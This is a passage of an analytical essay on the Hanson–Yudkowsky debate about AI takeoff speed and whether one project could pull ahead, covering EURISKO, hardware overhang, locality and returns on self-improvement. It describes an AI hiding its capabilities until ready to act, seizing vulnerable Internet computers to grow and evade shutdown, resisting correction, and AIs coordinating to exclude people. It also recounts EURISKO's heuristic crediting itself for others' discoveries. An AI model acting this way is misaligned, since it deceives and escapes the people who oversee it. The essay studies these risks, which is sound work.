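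People may also notice the takeoff late. One participant in the 2008 comments expected people to fail even if the takeoff lasted six months, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to act. Hiding would leave people less time to correct the AI even if it grew no faster, but the AI would already have to understand its situation and be good at deception.

Rapid self-improvement directly removes one form of correction, repair after failure, if the AI resists and has become strong enough to succeed. People can still learn from weaker systems during the years when they are driving the AI's improvement, and outside checks can survive a rapid gain in the AI's capability if the outsiders are improving just as fast.

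## Cascades, insight and resource windfalls as causes of sudden jumps

Reinvested gains can make an AI much more capable even if no single improvement is large, but Yudkowsky also expected some large ones. In posts of 24 and 25 November 2008, he listed five reasons to expect sudden jumps in ability: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic. Cycles and recursion are the feedback loops he illustrated with Fermi's pile. The other three don't require a loop, and neither do two more he added on 2 December: a windfall of computing power, and hardware that nobody yet knows how to use well.

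### Cascades and insights

A cascade is a series of different improvements, each of which leads to the next. The main historical example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is farming. Farmers stay in one place and trade repeatedly, so they need records of who owes what, and Yudkowsky thought writing grew out of those records. Farming also produced the surpluses and cities that let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. He thought writing and specialization mattered more to the growth of knowledge than farming itself did.

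A cascade can look like a sudden break in the record even when the force behind it stays constant. Yudkowsky guessed that human intelligence arose this way. Apes that got better at modelling one another also got better at modelling themselves, which made language possible, and language created politics, which rewarded wit. He claimed no authority for the details, but argued that our ancestors "fell up the stairs", because each step made the next more likely without any increase in selection pressure. He admitted that it seems very difficult to predict which improvements will cascade.

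Hanson found it implausible that writing was the main cause of faster growth after farming. He thought specialization was a better candidate, though its effect was also hard to see. Another commenter pointed out that small numbers of unspecialized nomads seem to have contributed ironworking, riding, saddles and firearms. But Hanson did not object to the idea of cascades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay, summarizes his view of technology as a chain in which gears lead to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with various people adding links over decades or centuries. This chain is also a cascade, but a slow one, so a cascade produces a jump only if its steps follow each other quickly.

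An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of abstract knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. To illustrate life without insight, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. They never acquire general addition, because they eventually have so many special cases that it would bring no further advantage. Evolution's nearest equivalent to an insight is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It can make far more kinds of protein than it did when it first evolved, so it made many later adaptations easier to evolve. One insight can lead to others, but nobody can redo Newton's work to get a calculus that is twice as powerful.

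Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, with many small and a few large. He had already used this idea to explain why Engelbart's team never pulled far ahead, arguing in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even seeing modern tools demonstrated would have helped Engelbart much. Hanson called a product's design "lumpy" when its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Neither debater had a way of counting the pieces that make up intelligence. If intelligence is lumpy, programmers who find a missing piece may see their AI leap ahead, but if it consists of thousands of small pieces, the total will rise gradually even if each one arrives suddenly.

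Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean methods that nobody foresaw. He wrote that Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few visionaries might have mentioned space travel, but hardly any would have thought of nanotechnology. If people build a mind smarter than themselves and it looks for a quick way to become smarter still, they should expect it to find routes they did not imagine. One commenter objected that people are also bad at predicting which seemingly impossible feats will come true, and that crackpots appeal to the same history. This objection weakens magic as evidence that an AI will become powerful. It has less force against magic as a warning about an AI that is already powerful, because failing to think of a route is then poor evidence that none exists.

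### EURISKO

Yudkowsky's test case for self-improvement without insight was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made.

EURISKO grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, which in 1976 appeared to discover mathematical concepts by itself. As Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987), AM made superintelligent machines seem within reach, but no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced AM's apparent limit to its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. AM could open up new fields but could not find powerful new heuristics for exploring them. Lenat therefore made heuristics another subject for the program to explore.

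Lenat explained how this worked in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so it could use one heuristic to examine and rewrite another. One heuristic was to generalize anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a second heuristic, loosening that heuristic's conditions by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these rules became a permanent part of the program, so EURISKO had learned something, on a very small scale, about how to improve itself.

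EURISKO's best-known success came in the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that fill more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave EURISKO a starting fleet of about twenty large ships, close to the best design the game's creators had found with their own computer model. EURISKO then simulated battles, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules. It arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange, this fleet lost about fifteen ships and destroyed five, but its opponent had only twenty. It won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played before.

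The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. According to the LessWrong wiki, they then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time.

EURISKO found loopholes in the rules, and Lenat didn't claim that it had discovered principles of naval warfare. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also helped it win. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other.

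EURISKO had less success in other areas. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it examined a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also hoped that the program would improve the code that controlled its own operation, but every attempt introduced bugs.

Yudkowsky concluded that EURISKO's improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. The program had better access to its own workings than people have to theirs, but it modified itself by blind variation or simple rules, and lacked the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search. So he held that a program's access to its own code is not enough for a takeoff.

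Lenat instead blamed the trouble on how his heuristics were represented. The early ones were long blocks of code, sometimes over a page, and almost any change broke them. He split the blocks into many labelled slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to three, and the same simple changes then began to produce useful heuristics. In 1983 he was still optimistic about the program and thought that representing knowledge well mattered even more than finding new heuristics. But people had to supply many concepts and starting heuristics for each new field. According to LessWrong, this led him to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts and concepts.

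Yudkowsky said that Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson objected that Lenat had a plausible theory of why AI needed so many facts, and that Yudkowsky should explain what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky answered with a list of his earlier essays. The disagreement affects what kind of takeoff to expect. If EURISKO lacked a few deep ideas about how to think, supplying them might produce a jump in ability, but if it lacked millions of facts, ability should grow as people or machines collect them.

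EURISKO's history doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The program ran on early-1980s workstations and a person corrected it every day, so it may have lacked ideas, facts, computing power or all three. It is good evidence that a program can rewrite its own rules without taking off, but no evidence that EURISKO would have taken off with insight.

### When an AI can do AI theory

Yudkowsky's diagnosis of EURISKO led to his central claim about the design of a self-improving AI, that it must be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, as well as its own source code. An AI that can only edit code is limited to changes that its existing methods happen to suggest, whereas one that understands why those methods work can look for better ones, as human researchers do. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to begin once an AI had this ability.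 He thought that would happen when its design was at or near the human level, though he called the intuition untrustworthy and said he had nothing better to go on. He added that the AI might reach that point through a cascade that had started earlier.

Several readers questioned the claim. One asked whether there was any evidence that insight works on building minds, as it had on problems of motion. Another predicted that every insight would eventually stop yielding improvements, as EURISKO's heuristics had. A third wrote that if the takeoff does not begin until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. He also argued that if programmers add one cognitive skill at a time, the rise should begin more gradually.

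Thousands of people produced the knowledge in that textbook, and any one of them who can do AI theory still improves the field slowly. An AI that reaches the level of one competent theorist adds only one researcher. A commenter raised this possibility when he asked whether the critical level of intelligence might be that of one AI researcher or that of all of them together. For the threshold to produce a jump, the AI must work much faster than a person, run in many copies, or combine ideas that are spread across different people. Each of these depends on computing power, so the claim about AI theory relies heavily on Yudkowsky's claims about hardware.

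### Windfalls and idle hardware

Yudkowsky illustrated a resource windfall with a moderately capable AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. Then it takes over the poorly defended computers on the Internet. He argued that patient, low-grade reasoning about a great deal of machine code could be enough for this. Or the AI might find profitable work and legally rent a huge amount of computing power. Either way, it now runs the same methods on far more hardware.

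How much extra computing power helps an AI depends on its methods. A crude search program may need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. A mind that understands the regularities of a problem does much better. He suggested that an AI somewhere in between might need 10,000 times the computing power to work ten times as fast.

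At that rate, the fifty years of planned changes would take five. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, they would take six months, and if it rose in direct proportion, less than two days. On Yudkowsky's cautious figure, the windfall alone would leave people years to respond. But he also expected every later improvement to the AI's code to be worth more, because it would run on 10,000 times as many machines, and this might push a dwindling chain of improvements past the threshold for growth.

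He also thought that giving one mind more hardware was different from adding more minds. A thousand scientists who have read a whole field between them are not equivalent to one scientist who has read all of it and can connect it, just as four chimpanzees do not make a human. This seems right for problems that require connecting distant facts. But research also includes experiments, which a bigger mind can't always speed up. One commenter mentioned the Large Hadron Collider and said that an AI reading the Internet would acquire only knowledge that people already had. Another replied that Yudkowsky expected an AI to need some observations, but far fewer than people suppose.

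An illegal windfall also makes the AI harder for its makers to switch off, because they control the original thousand processors but not the machines it has taken over. In a comment included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky added that an AI that had seized the Internet's vulnerable computers might defend them against other AIs. However, the theft would show everyone that the AI was out of control, perhaps while it was still weak enough to stop.

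Hardware overhang is the gap between what existing computers could do with the right software and what people know how to make them do. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while Yudkowsky put a neuron's rate at about a hundred spikes a second at best. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity was looking up stored answers, because neurons are too slow to work them out in time. If so, a medium-sized cluster of computers with the right design might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. The first successful AI program would then run at computer speed from the beginning, rather than starting at human speed and accelerating.

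A commenter called the account of the brain "patently false" and compared the brain to a graphics chip, which performs many real calculations in parallel. On that view, the difference between two billion and a hundred is a poor guide to how fast a computer could think. Yudkowsky had offered his view only as a suspicion. An overhang also requires software ideas to lag behind hardware. If each new AI already uses most of what its computers can do, there is less idle capacity for the next idea to use.

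Yudkowsky briefly mentioned a similar overhang in data. People may have already gathered evidence that a better reasoner could use to draw conclusions they have missed. Such an AI would gain knowledge quickly without new experiments, which partly answers the commenter who cited the collider.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

The best evidence for a natural threshold was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. By Yudkowsky's figures, the two share 95% of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago, and their brains have broadly similar anatomy. Yet only humans have science and cities. He thought this might mean that general intelligence works like a machine that becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear. He also pointed to the sudden appearance of more sophisticated tools tens of thousands of years ago. No human had rewritten a brain to produce the gap between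 chimpanzees and humans, so it would be an example of a jump without recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky called this only a "light suggestion" of a threshold. A few million years is long enough for evolution to make many complex changes, so the gap may come from a long cascade rather than from one final part. Natural selection also can't literally add a missing gear, since every earlier version of the brain had to work well enough for its owner to survive. He wondered whether the decisive change was the brain's ability to model itself, or perhaps greater curiosity. If it was curiosity, he expected AI to show no such jump, because programmers could give it the right motivation early on, which would make it more effective at lower levels of ability than human evolution suggests. He also allowed that perhaps none of this applied to AIs that people build. A commenter proposed language as the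 final part, arguing that chimpanzees can form simple concepts but words gave humans something concrete for handling abstract ones.

If that commenter was right, a second explanation for the gap between modern humans and chimpanzees is that language lets people keep what others have learned. Much of the gap would then be knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. An AI trained on human writing would start with much of that knowledge, so it would have less of a gap left to jump.

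The comparison also conflates two meanings of "sudden". A small change in design may have made a large difference in ability, but over a period that was short only by the standards of evolution. An AI's makers need to know how many versions they can build and test between the harmless one and the dangerous one. The human line passed through many intermediate forms, and if a cascade explains the gap, an AI might as well.

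### Learning from the systems before a jump

EURISKO is an early example of what people can learn from a weak system. The program rated one of its new heuristics almost as highly as it could, and Lenat was excited but could not see what the heuristic did so well. He monitored it and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards in it, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program beyond their reach. Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics should be deleted, and EURISKO happened to delete that one among the first.

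This was an ordinary repair. Lenat also learned that a self-modifying program may corrupt the measure of its own success. That warning is as useful for a strong AI as for a weak one, but the repair is less likely to work on a strong one. It worked because no heuristic could find a way around the protected code, and Yudkowsky held that an AI's makers should not rely on this kind of protection once the AI is smarter than they are.

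How much an AI's makers can study depends on the kind of jump. A cascade passes through stages, and people can examine each one for as long as it lasts. After a windfall, the AI runs the same program as before, so its makers can still learn from earlier tests, although, as with Hibbard's smiling faces, those tests won't reveal behaviour that serves the AI's goals only when it is powerful. Earlier tests are less useful after a deep insight, because the new system may work on principles that the old ones did not share. With a hardware overhang, people may never get to observe a slow version of the successful design.

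Fast growth and sudden jumps therefore threaten different chances of correction. If an AI leaps overnight from the level of a clever animal to that of a good engineer and then stays there for five years, its makers have time to repair it, and it may not be strong enough to stop them. But their years of experience with the weaker system may have taught them little about the new one. If the AI instead climbs smoothly through every level in a week, nobody has time to study the intermediate systems or repair the last one. Yudkowsky expected a jump followed by fast growth, which would remove both the chance to learn from weaker systems and the chance to repair the stronger one.

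He thought sudden jumps could happen without recursion. In his post of 2 December he called self-improvement the biggest and most interesting factor in a hard takeoff but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Human programmers could have the decisive insight, or run an ordinary design on vastly more computers. One commenter argued that machines might surpass people in every way without ever modifying themselves, because they would have perfect memory, easy copying and more hardware. Another replied that people who can build machines better than themselves have already improved on the human design, and that those machines should be able to do the same. That may be true, but a machine that surpasses its makers before it starts improving itself could still resist correction.

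A small jump may be enough if a feedback loop can produce the remaining gains. Without recursion, the jump has to be much larger, because it alone must take the AI from a level at which its makers can overrule it to one at which they cannot. The chimpanzee comparison is the only evidence in the 2008 posts for a natural jump of that size, and the first humans to make better tools still needed tens of thousands of years to turn their advantage into control of the planet.

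## Why one project was expected to pull ahead of all others

If an AI's makers can no longer overrule it, other people with AIs of similar strength might still stop it. Yudkowsky thought no one else would have such AIs, because he expected the gains from self-improvement to stay inside the project that produced them instead of spreading across an economy of many projects. The debaters called this locality. Yudkowsky argued for it mainly in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint.

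Hanson rejected the claim. In a summary printed in the same book, Kaj Sotala writes that Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Sotala, Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than these figures suggest. Hanson's list of 16 November included information leaks, shared standards and dependence on each other for supplies, which keep competitors close together. It also included conditions that pull them apart, such as advantages that build up with each win. Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list, but he and Hanson disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

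### The difficulty of trading parts of minds

Yudkowsky first described the future he thought Hanson expected, and warned that he might have it wrong. In this future, many different AIs each match or exceed people in a specialized field, but no single AI can do everything a person does. The AIs trade knowledge and skills so widely that the whole economy improves together, and existing people and companies share in the gains.

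Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could reach human level in a field such as biology and remain a specialist. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by methods quite unlike a human player's, but research in biology draws on a person's ability to form hypotheses, plan over long periods and connect different fields. A program that did this work as well as people do would need most of a general mind, and could then learn other jobs. Yudkowsky compared a world of narrow human-level AIs to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

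Yudkowsky's main argument was that AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Even if both run the same source code, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, and somebody has to design a common one before they can share ideas. This takes far more work if the AIs have different designs. Yudkowsky pointed out that programmers in 2008 could get databases of chess games and other examples, but did not buy learned content to plug into a new program. Each program did its own learning, and cheaper computing would make that easier still.

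The same barrier would keep an AI's improvements to its own code from spreading to other projects, because an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI with a different design. Yudkowsky allowed that abstract ideas, such as a new general algorithm, would spread more easily. But an AI that could understand such an idea and work out how to install it could already do AI theory, and he expected a takeoff to have begun by then.

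In "Underconstrained Abstractions", posted the next day, Yudkowsky told readers that they could check the lack of trade between AI programs by looking at the field. But the people who wrote those programs exchanged ideas through papers, textbooks and job changes, and an idea that a person can understand can reach a rival without a common machine language. The lack of trade between programs therefore holds rivals back only once an AI makes most of its own improvements, and only if people at other projects cannot see those improvements or cannot understand them.

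Hanson replied on 6 December that new technologies usually start out in many different forms and then converge, as cars did after some early ones ran on steam. Once an approach becomes popular, he argued, competitors build to its standards, and those who keep to unusual ones fall behind. He thought Yudkowsky was generalizing from visionaries, who always take incompatible approaches, while companies that sell software try much harder to match standards.

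Later events favour Hanson on convergence. Most of today's leading language models use variants of one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. As Yudkowsky expected, developers still can't easily take a skill out of one model and insert it into another. But they can train a model on another model's answers, which transfers some of the skill without a common internal language.

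### Secrecy and small leads

Projects might also deliberately keep their gains to themselves. Commenting on Hanson's list, Yudkowsky wrote that competitors share more information when they have similar values and expect gradual rewards, and less when each hopes to reach the Holy Grail first. He thought AI projects with different values were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

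A project has to keep its secret for as long as the takeoff lasts. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years might be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". The Manhattan Project supports him only in part. It hid its work on the atomic bomb from the public for about three years, but not from spies who helped the Soviet Union copy the bomb.

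If growth is fast enough, a day of secrecy might be enough for one project to pull ahead. In a passage that Hanson quotes in "Total Tech Wars" (29 November), Yudkowsky imagines a state that is the first to run researchers as software and leads its rivals by one day. With advanced nanotechnology already available, the researchers might reach 100,000 times human speed within an hour and a million times within another. The remaining 22 hours would give them about 2,500 years of thinking time. The state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a further trick.

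In a comment on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky said that the effect of sharing depends on how steeply a technology improves. If it improves smoothly enough, no project dominates even without sharing. If it improves more steeply, a project that works alone can pull ahead by compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If progress has "upward cliffs", one further discovery may let a project take over the world no matter what it shared before. He thought sharing would probably work for nanotechnology but expected cliffs in AI. His case for locality therefore rests less on small leads that grow than on sudden jumps in ability, for which his best evidence was the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

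### Hanson's case for a shared rise

Hanson started from three events that he thought had suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Chimpanzees could not copy humans, and humans displaced them. When farming and industry arrived, latecomers could copy the pioneers and still made big gains. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the two later cases, partly because people shared more standards. He expected AI to bring a worldwide jump in growth too, unless the new barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than the ones latecomers to farming and industry faced.

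The disagreement is over this condition. Yudkowsky's point about trading parts of minds is that the barrier would be like the one between species. Three events are also a small sample, and in 2013 Hanson himself called them a useful but weak guide.

He thought minds get most of their power from accumulated content, so he also doubted that one project could find an idea powerful enough to open such a gap. After the live debate in 2011, he cited Watson, the IBM program that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as an example of many small contributions combined. In his view, an AI could take over the world from a basement only if it had an insight that let it learn more in a few weeks than everybody else knew.

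Hanson added that the general advantages of machines over brains, such as silicon hardware and editable code, are reasons to expect AIs to outgrow people but not to expect one AI to outgrow all the others, because every AI team has them. His point weakens much of the 2008 case for locality.

In "What Core Argument?" (10 December 2008), Robin Hanson estimated how much an AI would have to grow to take over. He measured ability by total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. To the nearest power of ten, the world had ten billion people. An AI that began far below one person and ended up stronger than everybody combined would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky objected to these figures because he expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude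 before it developed nanotechnology, and more after that.

Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, which is much less extreme than Hanson's version. On Hanson's measure, though, an AI that started at the level of one person would still fall far short of the whole world. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on making up the difference with nanotechnology or something equally powerful, or on a single better mind doing what no number of ordinary minds can.

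Hanson put his objection more simply in a 2014 post, "I Still Don't Get Foom". He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to improve software, and that teams that find an improvement usually sell access to it, which helps others. He asked what would let one small project innovate faster than everyone else put together. In his view, self-improvement might explain how an AI could innovate so quickly, but not why nobody else would have a similar AI.

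In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson allowed for a local jump. Computers might become very cheap before anyone knew how to copy a human brain in software. A group that then found the last piece needed to do so could gain enormous wealth and, if it saw itself at war, might seek an overwhelming military advantage. This scenario resembles Yudkowsky's hardware overhang, and it would give one project a large lead without recursive self-improvement.

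Hanson thought it dangerous to treat a technology as a total war, because such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. Yudkowsky answered that the technology determines whether one party gets the option of taking over, regardless of anyone's attitude. Both may be right. Developers who expect the leader to win everything have a reason to stop sharing, which makes a large lead more likely.

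### AlphaGo Zero and the value of human content

The debaters returned to the question in October 2017, when the London laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, and within three days it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky argued that the program played better without centuries of human knowledge of Go. It was also a simple design from one laboratory rather than an assembly of parts from a large market. He counted this against Hanson's view of both content and locality.

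Hanson replied that computer science had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that together these had not come close to human-level AI. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as many practice games as it needs and score each one perfectly, which nobody can do for biology or politics. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple design can replace content supplied by humans within a closed game, but it gives little support to the claim that one project could outgrow an economy.

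Language models fit neither side's expectations well. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and developers have since got a long way with roughly that method. But much of their data is human writing, and Hanson also insisted that an AI would need to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content. Rival projects can collect most of the same writing, so having it gives any one of them little advantage.

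### Leads and lags between developers

Recent competition between developers looks more like Hanson's picture, with no developer pulling away from the rest. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, counted 17 changes of leader on its AI capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In May 2026 it reported that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by about four months.

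These figures describe a period in which people still directed most AI research. If AIs take over that research and progress speeds up, a lag of the same length will mean a larger difference in ability. If ability doubles every D weeks and a rival trails the leader by L weeks, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as able. The table applies this formula, which comes from neither the debaters nor Epoch, to the two lags.

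| Ability doubles every | Advantage from a lead of 7 weeks | Advantage from a lead of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Month | 3 times | 16 times |
| Week | 128 times | about 170,000 times |

If one project trails another by a fixed time and both grow exponentially with the same doubling time, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant however long growth continues. A small lead is therefore decisive only if the doubling time is short compared with the lag. If growth instead follows a curve that diverges at a finite date, even a one-day lead eventually gives an unlimited advantage.

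The lag could also change. Rivals now catch up partly by hiring each other's staff, reading published work and studying released products. Competitors couldn't hire away an AI that did most of a project's research, and the project may keep its best model for internal use, so an index of publicly tested models might not include it. But a rival's AI might become very good at reconstructing a discovery from a few hints, or at stealing it. The rapid changes of leader and the four-month lag are evidence against a runaway lead while people do the research, but they don't show which of these effects would be stronger once AIs do most of it.

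### Who could contain a failed system

Locality affects second attempts because it determines who can still act after a project loses control of its AI. If other developers are a few weeks behind and progress is slow, they have AIs nearly as capable as the one that failed. They can use these AIs to trace the failed one, repair the systems it has damaged and help the authorities shut down its computers. Civilization then gets a second attempt even if the original project doesn't. If the failed AI is 170,000 times as able as its nearest rival, courts and regulators may have no means of enforcing a decision against it.

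Hanson hoped that institutions would act before a failure. In posts of early December 2008, he suggested that competing projects exchange shares, so that the losers would still profit from the race. He compared AI developers to owners of pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay if their dogs hurt a neighbour. Insurers who feared large claims would test AIs for ways they might do harm and slow development where necessary. But insurance gives the right incentives only if insurers could pay for the worst accident they take seriously, and nobody could collect on a policy after an AI had taken over the world.

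In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson also said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses. Waiting makes sense if AI improves across the whole economy and gives warning as it does so, but much less sense if the first clear sign of danger is a project that nobody can catch.

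Yudkowsky did not think that a shared takeoff would save people either. Even if AIs traded all their improvements, he argued, nobody could install them in a human brain, so people would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology. He also argued that people could not rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that weaker partners still have something to trade, because trade also takes time and trust. An AI thinking thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining a problem in return for a slow and probably wrong answer. In a later comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he said he feared a shared takeoff because the AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut people out of their legal systems.

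Hanson expected the powerful to respect human property out of self-interest. He was thinking mainly of human minds copied into software, which would not exterminate people because that would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the copies. He thought even unproductive people would keep a tiny share of an enormous income, which would be plenty to live on. This protection works only if the powerful can't agree to exclude people while still protecting one another. Human societies have often made rules that protect some groups and exclude others, so Yudkowsky's worry about coordination seems reasonable.

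Several AIs can check one another only if they do not all fail together. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of having the wrong goals. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten have them is one in ten billion. If the faults all come from one flaw in a shared training method, the chance is still 10%. The leaks and shared standards that Hanson expected to keep projects level would also spread such flaws, because a rival that copies a method copies its mistakes. Projects could check one another best if they were close in ability but built their AIs in different ways. Yudkowsky expected projects to use different designs, but he also expected those differences to help one project pull ahead of the others.

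## The 2013 attempt to formalize returns on cognitive reinvestment

Much of the dispute over speed and locality depended on how much an AI gains by working on itself, which nobody had measured. Yudkowsky made this gain the subject of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page technical report published in 2013. In his announcement, *New report*, he called the paper a more compact successor to the debate. He asked what an investment in thinking returns, whether a mind can reinvest the return to make itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively. The investment could be more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. MIRI presented the question as an open problem in its research programme in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*.

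### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky sorts the possible answers by the multiplication factor k. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". The argument for a fizzle is that each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself then gains log(w). If it adds that gain to its work, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the sequence starts at 6.908, moves to 6.915 and then barely changes. An earlier version of the paper instead gave the series log(w) + log(log(w)) + ..., whose terms eventually turn negative and then become undefined. A commenter on the announcement caught the mistake, and the September 2013 version has the sequence that converges.

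A simple extension shows that an AI that keeps working does slightly better than this. Suppose its ability is the natural logarithm of all the work it has done, and it works at a rate equal to its ability. After a million units of time, its ability is about 16.6, compared with 13.8 for a worker who stays at a constant speed of 1. With logarithmic returns, reinvestment keeps raising ability, but only by a little.

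If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and economic growth speeds up until output doubles in between a month and a year. People have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

For an "explosion", Yudkowsky requires k to be well above 1 and each round of reinvestment to be short. He returns to Fermi's pile to explain the second condition, which he had left out in 2008. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile came late, from the decay of fission products. The immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow faster than the late neutrons arrived, and it doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

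For an AI, rewriting its own code or renting servers corresponds to the prompt neutrons, and building a chip factory to the delayed ones. Yudkowsky would rather have an investment that returns 0.1% an hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold over a year, than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. His premise about speed therefore depends on how much an AI can improve through quick changes before it needs slow ones.

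### Extrapolating a curve or modelling its causes

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. He asked why chips would keep improving at the old rate once such minds were designing them. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had cause and effect backwards, because the trend came from engineers thinking about chips, and engineers who thought faster should speed it up.

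He compares his objection to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters should model the preferences, technology and constraints behind such a trade-off, which economists call its microfoundations.

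Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. In a June 2008 post, Hanson applied the method to the jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry, with animal brains as a possible fourth. He estimated that after the next jump the economy would double every week to every month. He also argued that new abstractions should be shown to work on familiar subjects before anyone relies on them for distant ones. Econlib (2013), an economics site, sided with him in a comment on the e-book of the debate. It expected any superintelligence to arrive gradually and in many places, and it doubted the whole idea partly on the grounds that observation teaches more than imagination.

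In a 2010 post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that everyone picks a different set of past cases. One commenter had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a 0% success rate, while Hanson classed it with economic transitions. Yudkowsky called such exchanges "reference class tennis". In the 2013 paper he adds that the outside view works for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another, and that it should work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other.

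Hanson's forecasts centred on an economy of human minds copied into software. Yudkowsky objected that this counted only additional workers and left out minds that were faster, larger or better designed. He thought that adding workers would bring the smallest return of the four and better design the largest. Hanson replied to a draft of the paper that modellers usually have to leave out important factors, so omitting one from a formal model does not mean he considers it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but held that these omissions all bias the estimate downward.

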